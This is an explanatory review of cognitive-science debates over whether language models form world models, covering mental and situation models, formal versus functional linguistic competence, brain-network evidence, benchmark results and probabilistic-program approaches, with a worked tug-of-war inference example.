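# Cognitive scientists on language models and world models

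## What cognitive scientists mean by a world model

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a person, animal or machine uses to infer, predict and plan. The idea entered psychology in the 1940s as an explanation of how people reason, and computer programs designed around such a model date from the same decade. The idea is in dispute again because of language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text and then usually go through further training. These systems write fluently and answer questions about the world, but some cognitive scientists hold that mastering a language and modelling the world are different abilities, and that a system that learns by predicting text acquires the first more readily than the second.

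Two proposals state this view most fully. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, separate formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the other abilities a speaker needs to use language in the world). Lionel Wong, Gabriel Grand, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) proposed that understanding a sentence means translating it into a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random choices. Both proposals rely on the term "world model", which researchers use for several different things.

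### How a language model comes about

A language model starts as a network of simple units arranged in layers, with adjustable connections between them. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the connections slightly to make the same mistake less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, says this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The training signal contains no separate check on truth, objects or causes. The network learns only from text statistics, the patterns of which words occur with which others, and much of the dispute is about how much it can learn from them.

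Developers then train the network further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples of the work they want it to do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. Mahowald and colleagues point out that claims that language models have mastered some kind of reasoning often concern fine-tuned models. A chatbot's success therefore does not show that predicting text alone was enough.

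Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps for a mathematical reason. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do one after another. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to about T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each written token as a kind of working memory, and finds that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. These results describe what the design can compute in principle, and a given model may still use its steps badly. But following a changing situation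 is a sequential problem, and a system that writes down who now holds the key is keeping part of its record of the situation in the text.

### From small-scale models to situation models

The psychological idea dates from at least 1943, when Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* broke reasoning into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. In this way, an engineer can find out whether a bridge will hold without sending a train over it. Craik's favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine whose pulleys and levers add up oscillations of different frequencies to give a sum that rises and falls as the tide does. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it is a model because it shares the tide's "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same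 way in the respects that matter. Craik suggested that brains do the same, and that an animal carrying a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions could try out alternatives before acting. He offered this as a hypothesis, allowed that minds might work in other ways too, and noted that every model breaks down somewhere.

Until about 1980 most psychologists thought that people reason by a mental logic, reducing sentences to their logical form and applying rules of inference. In his 1983 book *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird argued instead that people imagine the possibilities a description allows and read the conclusion off them. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) reviews the evidence, some of it from puzzles about layout. One puzzle describes a row of three objects in two steps: A is left of B, and B is left of C. Two more objects, D and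 E, stand in front of A and C respectively, and the solver has to say where D is in relation to E. Someone using rules must first derive that A is to the left of C. If E is in front of B instead, that step is unnecessary, so the puzzle should be easier, but experiments found no reliable difference. The puzzle does get much harder when the description fits two layouts, as one would expect if people have to imagine both. In a related study of sentences with "or", Princeton students drew the right conclusion about 75% of the time when "or" ruled out both alternatives being true, and less than 30% when it allowed both and so left more possibilities to keep in mind.

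Reading researchers made the same change in the same year. Many psychologists had assumed that a reader who understands a text stores a representation of the text. In 1983, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch argued that the reader also builds a situation model, a mental model of what the text is about. Graesser and Zwaan describe three resulting levels of representation: the exact wording, which fades within a clause or so; the bare propositions; and the situation.

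*Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes a 1972 experiment with clear evidence that people remember the scene a sentence describes. John Bransford and colleagues read people a sentence about three turtles resting on a log while a fish swam beneath them. Later, many wrongly thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. People rarely made that mistake when the turtles rested beside the log. The change of wording is the same in both cases, but if the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the two sentences describe the same scene.

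Other findings in the same review suggest that building such models is not purely a verbal skill. Students who understood written stories well also tended to understand stories told in pictures (a correlation of .82), though attentiveness could explain some of that. In another study, eight- or nine-year-olds who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while novices four school grades above them recalled 42%. Zwaan and Radvansky also distinguish a schema, which is general knowledge of how a kind of event usually goes, such as a restaurant visit, from a situation model, which represents a particular event, such as one lunch at a restaurant.

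Here is a small case to try this on:

> Dana set the bath running and went down to answer the door. It was a neighbour, who stayed for forty minutes. Then a drop of water landed on the hall table.

Almost every reader concludes that the bath has overflowed, though no sentence mentions it. Readers also suppose that the tap is still on, the bathroom is above the hall, and more water is coming. They can work out what would have happened if events had been different. If Dana had left the plug out, for example, the table would probably be dry. They can also revise their conclusions. If they read next that a plumber had shut off the water that morning, they stop blaming the bath and start to think about the roof.

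The word "probably" is needed here because the drop might have come from a leaking pipe. Since the 2000s, a group of cognitive scientists has added degrees of belief to the older idea by describing mental models as networks of causes with probabilities attached. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) list cases where this approach has predicted people's judgments about falling objects, causes, and other people's beliefs and goals. They also concede that its main weakness is that each model handles only the considerations its designer put in. For example, a model of baths and ceilings can't account for a plumber unless its designer included one.

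### Definitions that pull apart

Mahowald and colleagues divide the notion of a world model into world knowledge and situation tracking. World knowledge is factual and commonsense knowledge, for example that baths overflow and that water leaks through floors. Situation tracking means keeping a record of particular people and things and updating it as the account goes on, for example that *this* tap is on and that Dana is downstairs. The division resembles the one between schemas and situation models. A reader needs both world knowledge and situation tracking to explain the drop of water.

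Tenenbaum is a co-author of that paper, but means something more demanding when writing alone. For Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, intelligence begins with the capacity to model a changing world, to infer its present state and the likely effects of one's actions, and to choose among those actions. An agent weighs how good each possible outcome would be, how probable the action makes it, and what the action costs. In the simplest case:

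value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its reward) − cost of the action

The probabilities come partly from memory of similar cases and partly from mental simulation, which matters most in situations that are new to the agent. In Dana's case, this is the difference between understanding why the table is wet and seeing that running upstairs to the tap is better than fetching a bowl. According to Tenenbaum, the capacity comes before language, and both mice and infants have a version of it.

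In AI, the survey *World Models* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which a world model is an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. Such a model gives p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the present state sₜ and the action aₜ. The definition doesn't specify how the model is organised inside, so even numbers with no discernible structure qualify if they predict well, whereas Tenenbaum wants parts that correspond to objects, agents and causes.

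Many researchers who look inside language models use the phrase much more loosely, for any internal state that tracks the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, have tried to make this sense exact. Let W be the world, α the process that turns it into input for the network, and f₁ the first part of the network's computation, which ends in some pattern of internal activity. Let M be a simplified picture of W. In the bath story M might hold just two facts, whether the tap is on and which floor Dana is on. The network contains M as a world model if two functions φ and g exist such that

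φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

φ computes the picture directly from the world, g computes it from the network's activity, and the two results must agree. Both functions must be simple. Otherwise g could construct the picture itself instead of finding it in the network's activity, and almost any network would count as having a world model.

Li and colleagues also require that, for the model to count as *learned*, no equally simple function can read M directly from the input. This test is strict because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of geography and social facts. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, a set of tests for language models, is motivated by the same difficulty of telling knowledge of concepts apart from knowledge of which words occur together. The definition does not require any ability to work out the results of actions. Its proposers left that for later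 work, and they call the probabilistic causal models of cognitive science "a very strong meaning" of the term.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, has arranged the possibilities on a scale, which Melanie Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The scale rises from a table of memorised answers to a map, then an orrery, then a simulator. An orrery is a clockwork solar system that shows how the planets move, but it can't show what would happen if the sun were heavier. A simulator can. For Dana's house, a map gives the position of the tap, an orrery shows the water rising minute by minute, and only a simulator can show what would happen if someone pulled the plug.

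So one system can have a world model in one sense and lack it in another. If researchers can read "tap on, Dana downstairs" from a network's activity after it has processed the story, the network has a world model in the loose sense and has done some situation tracking. If it cannot work out what pulling the plug would do, it has no world model in Tenenbaum's sense. Another system might correctly explain what happens to a bath left running for forty minutes, yet a page later have Dana step into a dry bathroom. That system has world knowledge but tracks situations poorly. Mahowald and colleagues give a real example of such a lapse: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Tracking may not always be the weak spot, though. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that quite small models do it better than people. A plumbing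 simulator, by contrast, can predict the effect of every turn of the tap, but it has no concept of a neighbour and could not read the story.

### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about language models and world models often run together three claims:

1. People think with structured models, whose parts stand for objects, agents and causes.
2. Predicting text cannot produce such models.
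3. Machines should have such models built in.

Someone can accept the claim about people and still expect a network to learn similar models from text. If text is not enough, a network might still learn them from video or from practice in the world, with nothing built in. A machine also might not need human-like models.

The claim that people have world models goes back to Craik, though its supporters disagree about what form the models take. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the language of thought describes thoughts composed like sentences, and lists maps and image-like representations among the rival formats.

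Researchers disagree widely about how much a system can learn by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks text is a projection of the world, and that a network that predicts it well enough learns a model of the world. Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that a system trained on language alone will never come near human intelligence. Tenenbaum is more mildly sceptical, and calls scaling up prediction a bet worth making "at least if you have a trillion dollars". Mahowald and colleagues consider the prediction objective insufficient by itself, but explicitly do not rule out functional competence in models that learn from language.

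Building a world model into a program is the oldest approach in AI. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus traces it to Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s, which updated a model of the game after every move. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, similarly used a model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them. According to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, hand-made models like these failed in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Tenenbaum wants to start again with an architecture for modelling the world and add language later. Mahowald and colleagues think that human-like use of language will need separate machinery for language and for the rest of thought, but they leave open whether engineers design that separation or training produces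 it.

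## Formal and functional linguistic competence

People who hear a sentence usually assume that whoever produced it was thinking. In 1950, Turing based a test of machine intelligence on that assumption, using conversation to find out whether a machine could pass for a person. Mahowald and colleagues argue that the assumption fails for language models and leads people into two fallacies. One is that a system that is good at language must be good at thought, which led people to see intelligence in Eliza, a very simple dialogue program of the 1960s. The other is that a system that is bad at thought must be bad at language, so that a chatbot's mistakes about the world prove that it is a poor model of English. The two fallacies are logically equivalent, and anyone who distinguishes language ability from thinking ability can reject both.

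### Where the line falls

Mahowald and colleagues define formal linguistic competence as the set of capacities required to produce and comprehend a given language. An English speaker knows that *blick* could be a word and *bnick* could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes *are* even though the nearest noun is singular. This knowledge includes oddities as well as rules. For example, "a days" is wrong, but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

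Functional linguistic competence is the set of abilities that people need to use language in real situations but that are not specific to language. The paper covers four domains: formal reasoning (logic, mathematics and solving new kinds of problem), world knowledge, situation tracking and social reasoning. Understanding the story about Dana's bath requires world knowledge and situation tracking. It also requires social reasoning, because the reader has to realise that Dana, chatting at the door, has forgotten the tap.

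The paper divides meaning between formal and functional competence. Formal competence covers the meanings of words and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence. General conceptual knowledge belongs to functional competence, because people can use it without words, for instance to understand a picture. Understanding that "the bath overflowed" is about the bath therefore takes formal competence, while expecting a wet floor takes functional competence. This division is hard to apply because patterns of words also carry a great deal of information about floors and baths. In a 2026 paper with Colton Casto, three of the paper's authors conceded that the exact boundary is "somewhat elusive", especially for meaning.

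### The evidence from the brain

Researchers distinguish formal from functional competence because the human brain seems to separate them. They first find each person's language network by looking for areas that respond more to sentences than to controls such as lists of made-up words. They then measure activity in the same areas during other tasks. The network responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but hardly responds when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music, sort objects into categories or think about what someone else believes. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) review this work in *The language network as a natural kind* and describe the network as strongly interconnected and similarly responsive to spoken and written language.

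Brain damage can show that an area is necessary for an ability, which brain scans can't. The most striking cases are people with global aphasia, who can no longer say or understand more than a small set of words. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. People with semantic dementia have roughly the opposite problem. They can still speak but forget facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

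Studies of people with aphasia are good evidence that adults can think without language, but much weaker evidence that thinking could develop without it, since these people usually had decades of language first. Mahowald and colleagues note that babies learn new categories more easily when the categories come with names, and that children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late.

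Functional competence depends on several brain networks. Formal reasoning relies on the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task, even when the problem is stated in words. A separate network supports reasoning about other minds. The language network doesn't appear to follow anything longer than a clause, so other brain areas must keep track of a story.

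### Shallow and deep understanding

If the language network processes nothing longer than a clause, full understanding must also depend on something else. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, a proposal first posted in November 2025, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) call the network's own contribution shallow understanding, a fairly abstract representation of a sentence's meaning derived only from experience of how people use words. This representation stays similar across paraphrases and even across languages. But the network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park, so it apparently doesn't check what it represents against knowledge of the world. Casto and colleagues point out that this is useful, because people couldn't learn from language that owls have no eyeballs unless they could represent a sentence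 before believing it.

Under this hypothesis, deep understanding requires the language network to export information to other systems, which build models of minds, objects and places. Information about the drop on Dana's hall table would probably go to frontal and parietal areas that people use for intuitive physics.

The evidence is clear for only one destination, the network for thinking about minds. One of its areas, at the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes, responds strongly when people read about what a character believes, but not when they read a passage that calls for a logically similar inference about a physical representation. It responds even when nobody asks the reader a question, and it also responds to silent films about people's thoughts. The areas for intuitive physics respond more to verbal problems about objects than to verbal problems about people, but the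 participants had been told to solve those problems. The evidence on places is preliminary. The well-known finding that reading "kick" activates the brain's leg area belongs to a literature in which some effects depend heavily on the task and others have failed to replicate. Nobody knows yet whether reading a description of a face activates the areas that recognise faces.

Casto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure from behaviour how deeply someone has understood a sentence. Without one, it is hard to falsify the claim that deep understanding requires export. Activity in the relevant brain area isn't enough to show deep understanding either, because a reader may try to build a mental model and fail. The hypothesis also leaves open how much of ordinary comprehension is deep, since someone half-listening to a spouse's complaints, for example, may export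 very little.

### Disputes about the network

Not all neuroscientists accept this picture of the language network. Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, agree with Fedorenko's group that the back of the temporal lobe may be the network's most critical part, but they think different parts do different things. Murphy and Woolnough also criticise the field for relying too heavily on brain scans that show selectivity, according to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which changes slowly compared with the speed of reading. Woolnough, Donos and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporally distributed frontotemporal networks for sentence reading*, used electrodes implanted in patients' brains to study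 whether parts of the network contribute differently.

Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, had already set out the opposite view. In *The internal architecture of language*, last updated in May 2024, three months before the letter, the lab denies that syntax has a "hub" and describes sensitivity to sentence structure throughout the network. According to an Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on syntax, damage to any part of the network causes similar difficulties in understanding sentences.

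This argument is about the network's internal structure, and the formal/functional distinction could survive either outcome because it depends only on the network's outer boundary. Forkel and Hagoort (2024) challenge the distinction more directly in *Redefining language networks*, because they look beyond localised regions to the connections between them. Hanna and colleagues cite them as questioning whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. Another Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article describes a view of this kind, in which specialised subnetworks, joined by long-range fibres, work with sensory and general-purpose areas to make fluent communication possible.

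Casto and colleagues give the fullest answer to objections about the boundary, responding to the claim that the entire brain is at work in language. They accept that stories produce activity in many places, but reply that all linguistic input passes through the language network first, and that the other areas also respond to pictures and films. The visual system can also set off activity all over the brain, and no one concludes that the whole brain is the visual system. Some newer evidence supports a real boundary. According to Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain's Language Network*, researchers could pick out the network from the way activity rises and falls together across the brain, even in scans of people doing tasks without language. That makes the network a stable unit, but it doesn't settle the harder part of the objection, which is how cleanly one can divide the work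 of an actual conversation.

### Language models as of 2023

Mahowald and colleagues then apply the distinction to machines. Their main evidence about formal competence comes from BLiMP, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Bert knew what many writers find" and "Bert knew that many writers find". A model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In 2023 the best entry in the BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on no more text than a child might hear, scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people.

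Models also learned constructions that they had almost no chance to memorise. They accept "surprising though I know it may be", a pattern that occurs 58 times in a collection of 7 billion sentences. Some linguists had long argued that nobody could learn such constructions from the statistics of text, and the paper treats that claim as overturned.

The models' functional competence was uneven. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still failed with large numbers. Rewording a question could change the answer. Models also referred to things that the text had just said did not exist, such as Arthur's brown dog after the text said he had no dog. In the standard false-belief test, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model must say where the absent character will look for it. One study reported that models had mastered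 such stories. In another study, the models' scores fell below chance after small changes to the stories, such as having someone tell the absent character where the object was.

The paper illustrates the gap with the sentence "The better the syntax, the better the semantics." Models handled its form well, but when then told that the syntax was better, they could have trouble inferring that the semantics was better too.

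The paper did not treat these failures as permanent, because people put so much of their knowledge into words that a model could in principle learn much of functional competence from text alone. It argued that word prediction reliably produces formal competence but cannot be relied on to produce functional competence.

### What has changed since

The list of failures no longer describes the best systems. Earlier models struggled to add three-digit numbers, but AFP reported in July 2026, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs.

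This refutes the view that neural networks cannot do formal reasoning. It is less of a problem for Mahowald and colleagues, because developers train today's reasoning systems well beyond word prediction, and mathematics suits that extra training particularly well. Mahowald and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that developers were moving from simply scaling up prediction to targeted methods, and the progress since then has come largely from such methods.

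However, the thesis becomes harder to test if success after extra training never counts against it, because then only models without extra training can test it. Two groups of such models are informative.

The small models of the BabyLM challenge are tested on both BLiMP and Elements of World Knowledge, a benchmark that Ivanova and colleagues built to measure functional competence with materials as simple as BLiMP's. Its 4,374 items cover 11 domains, from helping and hindering to left and right, and each tests whether a model can match a statement to the context that makes it plausible. For example, a model might have to decide whether "Dana is above Sam" fits better after "Dana is upstairs and Sam is in the hall" or after "Sam is upstairs and Dana is in the hall." Guessing gets half of the items right. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists both tests in the official 2026 competition.

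In recent results from the BabyLM competition, models score much higher on BLiMP, a test of grammar, than on world knowledge. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) reports 66% to 71% on BLiMP and 50% to 51% on Elements of World Knowledge. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that its baseline model scored 72% on BLiMP and near chance on world knowledge. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) reports that scores rose with more training text. From the 10-million-word track to the 100-million-word track, average BLiMP scores rose by about eight points, to 73%, and world-knowledge scores by about two and a half, to 54%.

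So the amount of text a child encounters teaches a model a good deal of grammar but almost no world knowledge that these tests can detect. The finding about world knowledge is tentative. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats Elements of World Knowledge as supplementary because the scores look noisy. The competition's test of situation tracking is even less reliable. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) found that one common type of model scores about 42% on it before any training, and does best on the items that should be hardest. The trained models in *Mask and You Shall Receive* scored 40% to 44% on it.

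The second group consists of larger models that have had only the prediction stage. Hanna and colleagues tested five of them, with 2 to 8 billion adjustable connections each, on ten tasks:

| Task | Example | Accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal* | | |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → *are* | 92–98% |
| Pronoun agreement | "Maria said that" → *she* | 98–100% |
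| Negative polarity | choosing *never* over *ever* | 98–100% |
| Category words | "Roses are a type of" → *flower* | 97–99% |
| Plurals of invented words | one *trult*, two → *trults* | 86–93% |
| *Functional* | | |
| Who receives the object | Alice and Bob are at a store; Alice gives water to → *Bob* | 55–79% |
| Entity tracking | which object is in Box F | 42–99% |
| Coloured objects | what colour the textbook is | 55–100% |
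| Later dates | a war from 1842 to 18__ | 87–100% |
| Capital cities | "France, whose capital," → *Paris* | 93–97% |

The comparison is rough because some tasks offer a choice between two kinds of answer, while others require the model's top guess to be right. Still, the pattern is close to what the 2024 paper described. Every model does well on every formal task, but functional scores vary by task and model. The table also shows that prediction alone, with enough text, can produce substantial functional competence, so a version of the thesis that denied this would be wrong.

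Extra training doesn't automatically make a model's abilities more even. In *SpatialText* (2026), a text-only test of spatial understanding, most models scored above 85% at retrieving facts stated in a description. But three fairly small open models scored only 60% to 70% overall, and a model trained to reason step by step scored 37%. None of these was among the strongest systems of 2026.

### Built-in and emergent modularity

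The 2024 paper's most speculative suggestion is that machines will need the brain's division of labour. Mahowald and colleagues describe two ways to achieve this. In architectural modularity, engineers connect a language model to separate components, such as a memory, a calculator or a planner, or have it translate a question into code for another program to run. In emergent modularity, engineers train one network and the specialisation develops during training, perhaps helped by a design that sends different inputs through different parts. They think building in the separation is probably the safer way to get humanlike use of language, but accept that a system without any such division could in theory behave the same way.

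Hanna and colleagues looked for emergent modularity in their five models. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that can do the task without the rest of the network. Take subject–verb agreement. They ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and on a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", and estimated how much each connection affected the choice between *are* and *is*. Then they kept the most influential connections and fed everything else the activity from the corrupted sentence. If the model still chose *are*, the circuit was doing the work. Their measure of success is faithfulness:

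F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the whole model's score on the task, m_∅ is its score on corrupted input, and m_C is its score when only the circuit gets the proper input. A value of 1 means the circuit accounts for everything the model does on the task. They took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. For subject–verb agreement, this circuit contained on average 0.71% of the model's connections.

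If models had something like the brain's language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks. But the formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another than with the functional circuits. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. Circuits for plain sums and for repeating random tokens overlapped with the formal circuits about as little as the functional circuits did, which suggests that the functional circuits don't contain the formal ones, even though the functional tasks were also in English.

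Hanna and colleagues got a different result from the overlap count when they ran each task using the circuit for another task and computed the faithfulness again. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but between formal and functional tasks it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks were in the same group, and the grouping was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons. They argue that this measure deserves weight because it depends on how much each connection matters, whereas the overlap count treats all connections equally.

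The separation between formal and functional tasks is real but weak. A median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another. The study left out social reasoning because models of this size are too poor at it for a circuit to be worth finding. If some separation already exists in models that are still unreliable at tracking objects, separation alone is not enough to make a system good at functional tasks.

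Researchers disagree about how the brain's language network is organized, and how much the models differ from brains in this respect depends on who is right. Hanna and colleagues compare the models with Fedorenko's account, in which the whole network handles every aspect of language in much the same way. By that standard, the models' scattered formal circuits look unlike the brain's organization. If Murphy and Woolnough are right that different parts of the network do different things, brains may share this scatter.

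## Translating sentences into probabilistic programs

If language and thinking are separate systems, a listener has to get information from one into the other. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose that the listener translates each sentence into an expression in an internal code, then reasons in that code. They call this rational meaning construction. In their computer version, a language model only translates, which mainly requires formal competence, and a separate program does the reasoning.

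The internal code comes from the older idea of a language of thought. Pure logic has no natural way to express "probably", so some cognitive scientists now favour a probabilistic language of thought, the hypothesis that people think by composing and running something like probabilistic programs. Each run of such a program produces one possible situation, and over many runs the more likely situations appear more often. The program's parts are also reusable, so once it has a function for how hard a player pulls on a rope, it can apply that function to a new player or team.

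Wong and colleagues use a language model for translation because words map onto meanings in regular ways that recur across conversations, and statistical learning is good at picking up such patterns for reuse. They leave reasoning to a separate program because people also have to reason about situations no one has met before, where stored patterns may not help. But the argument depends on reasoning being much less repetitive than language. If a network could learn general ways of reasoning from examples, the case for a separate program would be weaker.

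### From sentences to code

The simplest case in the paper is a tug-of-war tournament, a setting psychologists had already used to study how people judge hidden traits from a few results. The world model is a short program in Church, a language for probabilistic programs. It gives each player a strength, drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. It also gives each player a laziness between 0 and 1, which sets how likely they are to slack off in a match.

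Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on source code as well as text, does the translating. Its prompt contains the world model, a handful of sample translations and the new sentence, and Codex continues with a line of Church. The line does one of three things:

- `define` adds a concept, such as a team called "the faculty".
- `condition` records something that happened, which rules out every situation in which it did not happen.
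- `query` asks a question.

Codex handles varied wording well. In one set of sentences about Josh's victories, none contained "won" or "against", but Codex expressed them all with the function `won-against`. It also has to turn vague words into numbers. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. Wong and colleagues admit that such thresholds are arbitrary, and that translation loses some of the meaning. For example, "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh" suggests that Lio and Alex worked well together, but the code records only that they lost. A person still had to mark each sentence as a statement or a question.

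Church then computes the answer by rejection sampling. It runs the world model many times, discards every run that contradicts a `condition`, and collects the answers to the `query` from the rest. After Josh's three victories, it estimated his strength at a little less than one standard deviation above average and gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 24% chance of beating him.

### An upset, worked by hand

In the story, Gabe then beats Josh, so either Gabe is very strong or Josh wasn't trying. The following version uses made-up numbers, not the paper's, to keep the sums short enough to do by hand.

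Suppose everyone knows that Josh is strong and pulls with a force of 10. Gabe is either strong (10) or average (6), with a probability of 1/2 each. Either player is lazy in a given match with a probability of 1/5, which halves the pull. The stronger pull wins, and a coin flip settles ties. In Church, `(flip 0.2)` comes out true one time in five, and the text after a semicolon is a comment:

```
(define gabe-strength (if (flip 0.5) 10 6))
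(define josh-lazy (flip 0.2))
(define gabe-lazy (flip 0.2))
(define josh-pull (if josh-lazy 5 10))
(define gabe-pull (if gabe-lazy (/ gabe-strength 2) gabe-strength))
(define gabe-won
  (if (= gabe-pull josh-pull) (flip 0.5) (> gabe-pull josh-pull)))

(condition gabe-won)            ; "Gabe beat Josh."
(query (= gabe-strength 10))    ; "Is Gabe strong?"        0.76
(query josh-lazy)               ; "Was Josh slacking?"     0.52
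(condition josh-lazy)           ; "Josh was slacking."
(query (= gabe-strength 10))    ; "Is Gabe strong, then?"  0.53
```

The `define` lines are the world model, and the last five lines are what a translator would add as the conversation goes on. To check the answers, list the ways in which Gabe can win and the probability of each:

| | Gabe is strong | Gabe is average |
|---|---|---|
| Both players try | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × ½ = 0.16 | 0 |
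| Only Josh is lazy | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Both are lazy | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × ½ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Gabe wins with a probability of 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33. Conditioning on the win means keeping only these cases and asking what share of them has the property in question:

P(Gabe strong | Gabe won) = 0.25 / 0.33 = 0.76

P(Josh lazy | Gabe won) = (0.08 + 0.01 + 0.08) / 0.33 = 0.52

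P(Gabe strong | Gabe won and Josh lazy) = (0.08 + 0.01) / (0.08 + 0.01 + 0.08) = 0.53

The win raises the probability that Gabe is strong from 0.50 to 0.76, and the probability that Josh was lazy from 0.20 to 0.52. When someone adds that Josh was lazy, the probability that Gabe is strong falls to 0.53, because Josh's laziness already explains most of the surprise. If Josh had tried, Gabe would have to be strong, because an average player can't beat Josh at full effort. These changes follow from the program's model of how matches work, without any rule about excuses. Rejection sampling gets the same numbers by counting. Out of 1,000 simulated matches, it would keep about 330, and Gabe would be strong in about 250 of those.

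### Four domains and a hand-written world

Wong and colleagues apply the method to four domains: probabilistic reasoning, as in the tug-of-war; logical and relational reasoning; visual and physical reasoning, where the code calls a graphics program or a physics simulator; and social reasoning about people's goals and plans. Their example of relational reasoning is a family in which Avery and Blake are sisters and their father, Charlie, is Dana's grandfather. Dana's parent could be either sister, or perhaps a sibling no one has mentioned. Learning that Blake has two children makes her more likely to be Dana's parent, but she can't be if Dana turns out to be an only child.

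The paper calls these dialogues "illustrative and pedagogical", and they are not a systematic test. They show that a language model can produce sensible translations and that the resulting inferences look reasonable. They don't measure how often translation fails, or how closely the answers match those of a group of people. In some informal checks, language models working without Church sometimes gave similar answers, but diverged from the researchers' intuitions more often on complicated variations.

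The main weakness is that people wrote the world models, so the method has the same limits as earlier hand-made ones. The tug-of-war program, for example, can't incorporate a remark that players tire during a tournament. Later, the paper explores how language could add concepts to a world model or build a new one. But in 2026 Tenenbaum still conceded that, wherever such models predict human reasoning well, the code was written "at least partly by human cognitive scientists". This is inconvenient for engineers but a more serious problem for a theory of the mind, because no one programs a child's knowledge of the world.

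### A small model for each problem

The model synthesis architecture is an attempt to fill this gap. Tyler Brooke-Wilson proposed it in a doctoral dissertation at MIT, and Wong and colleagues built and tested a version in 2025. On this proposal, the mind builds a small, temporary model of whatever seems relevant to each problem and reasons inside it, rather than keeping one enormous model of everything. A person working out why water is dripping on Dana's hall table would include a tap, a bath and a floor in the model, and leave out the rules of basketball.

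In mathematical terms, an ideal reasoner would work out the probability of each answer given the problem and everything the reasoner knows. That calculation is usually far too large. The architecture replaces it with a smaller one:

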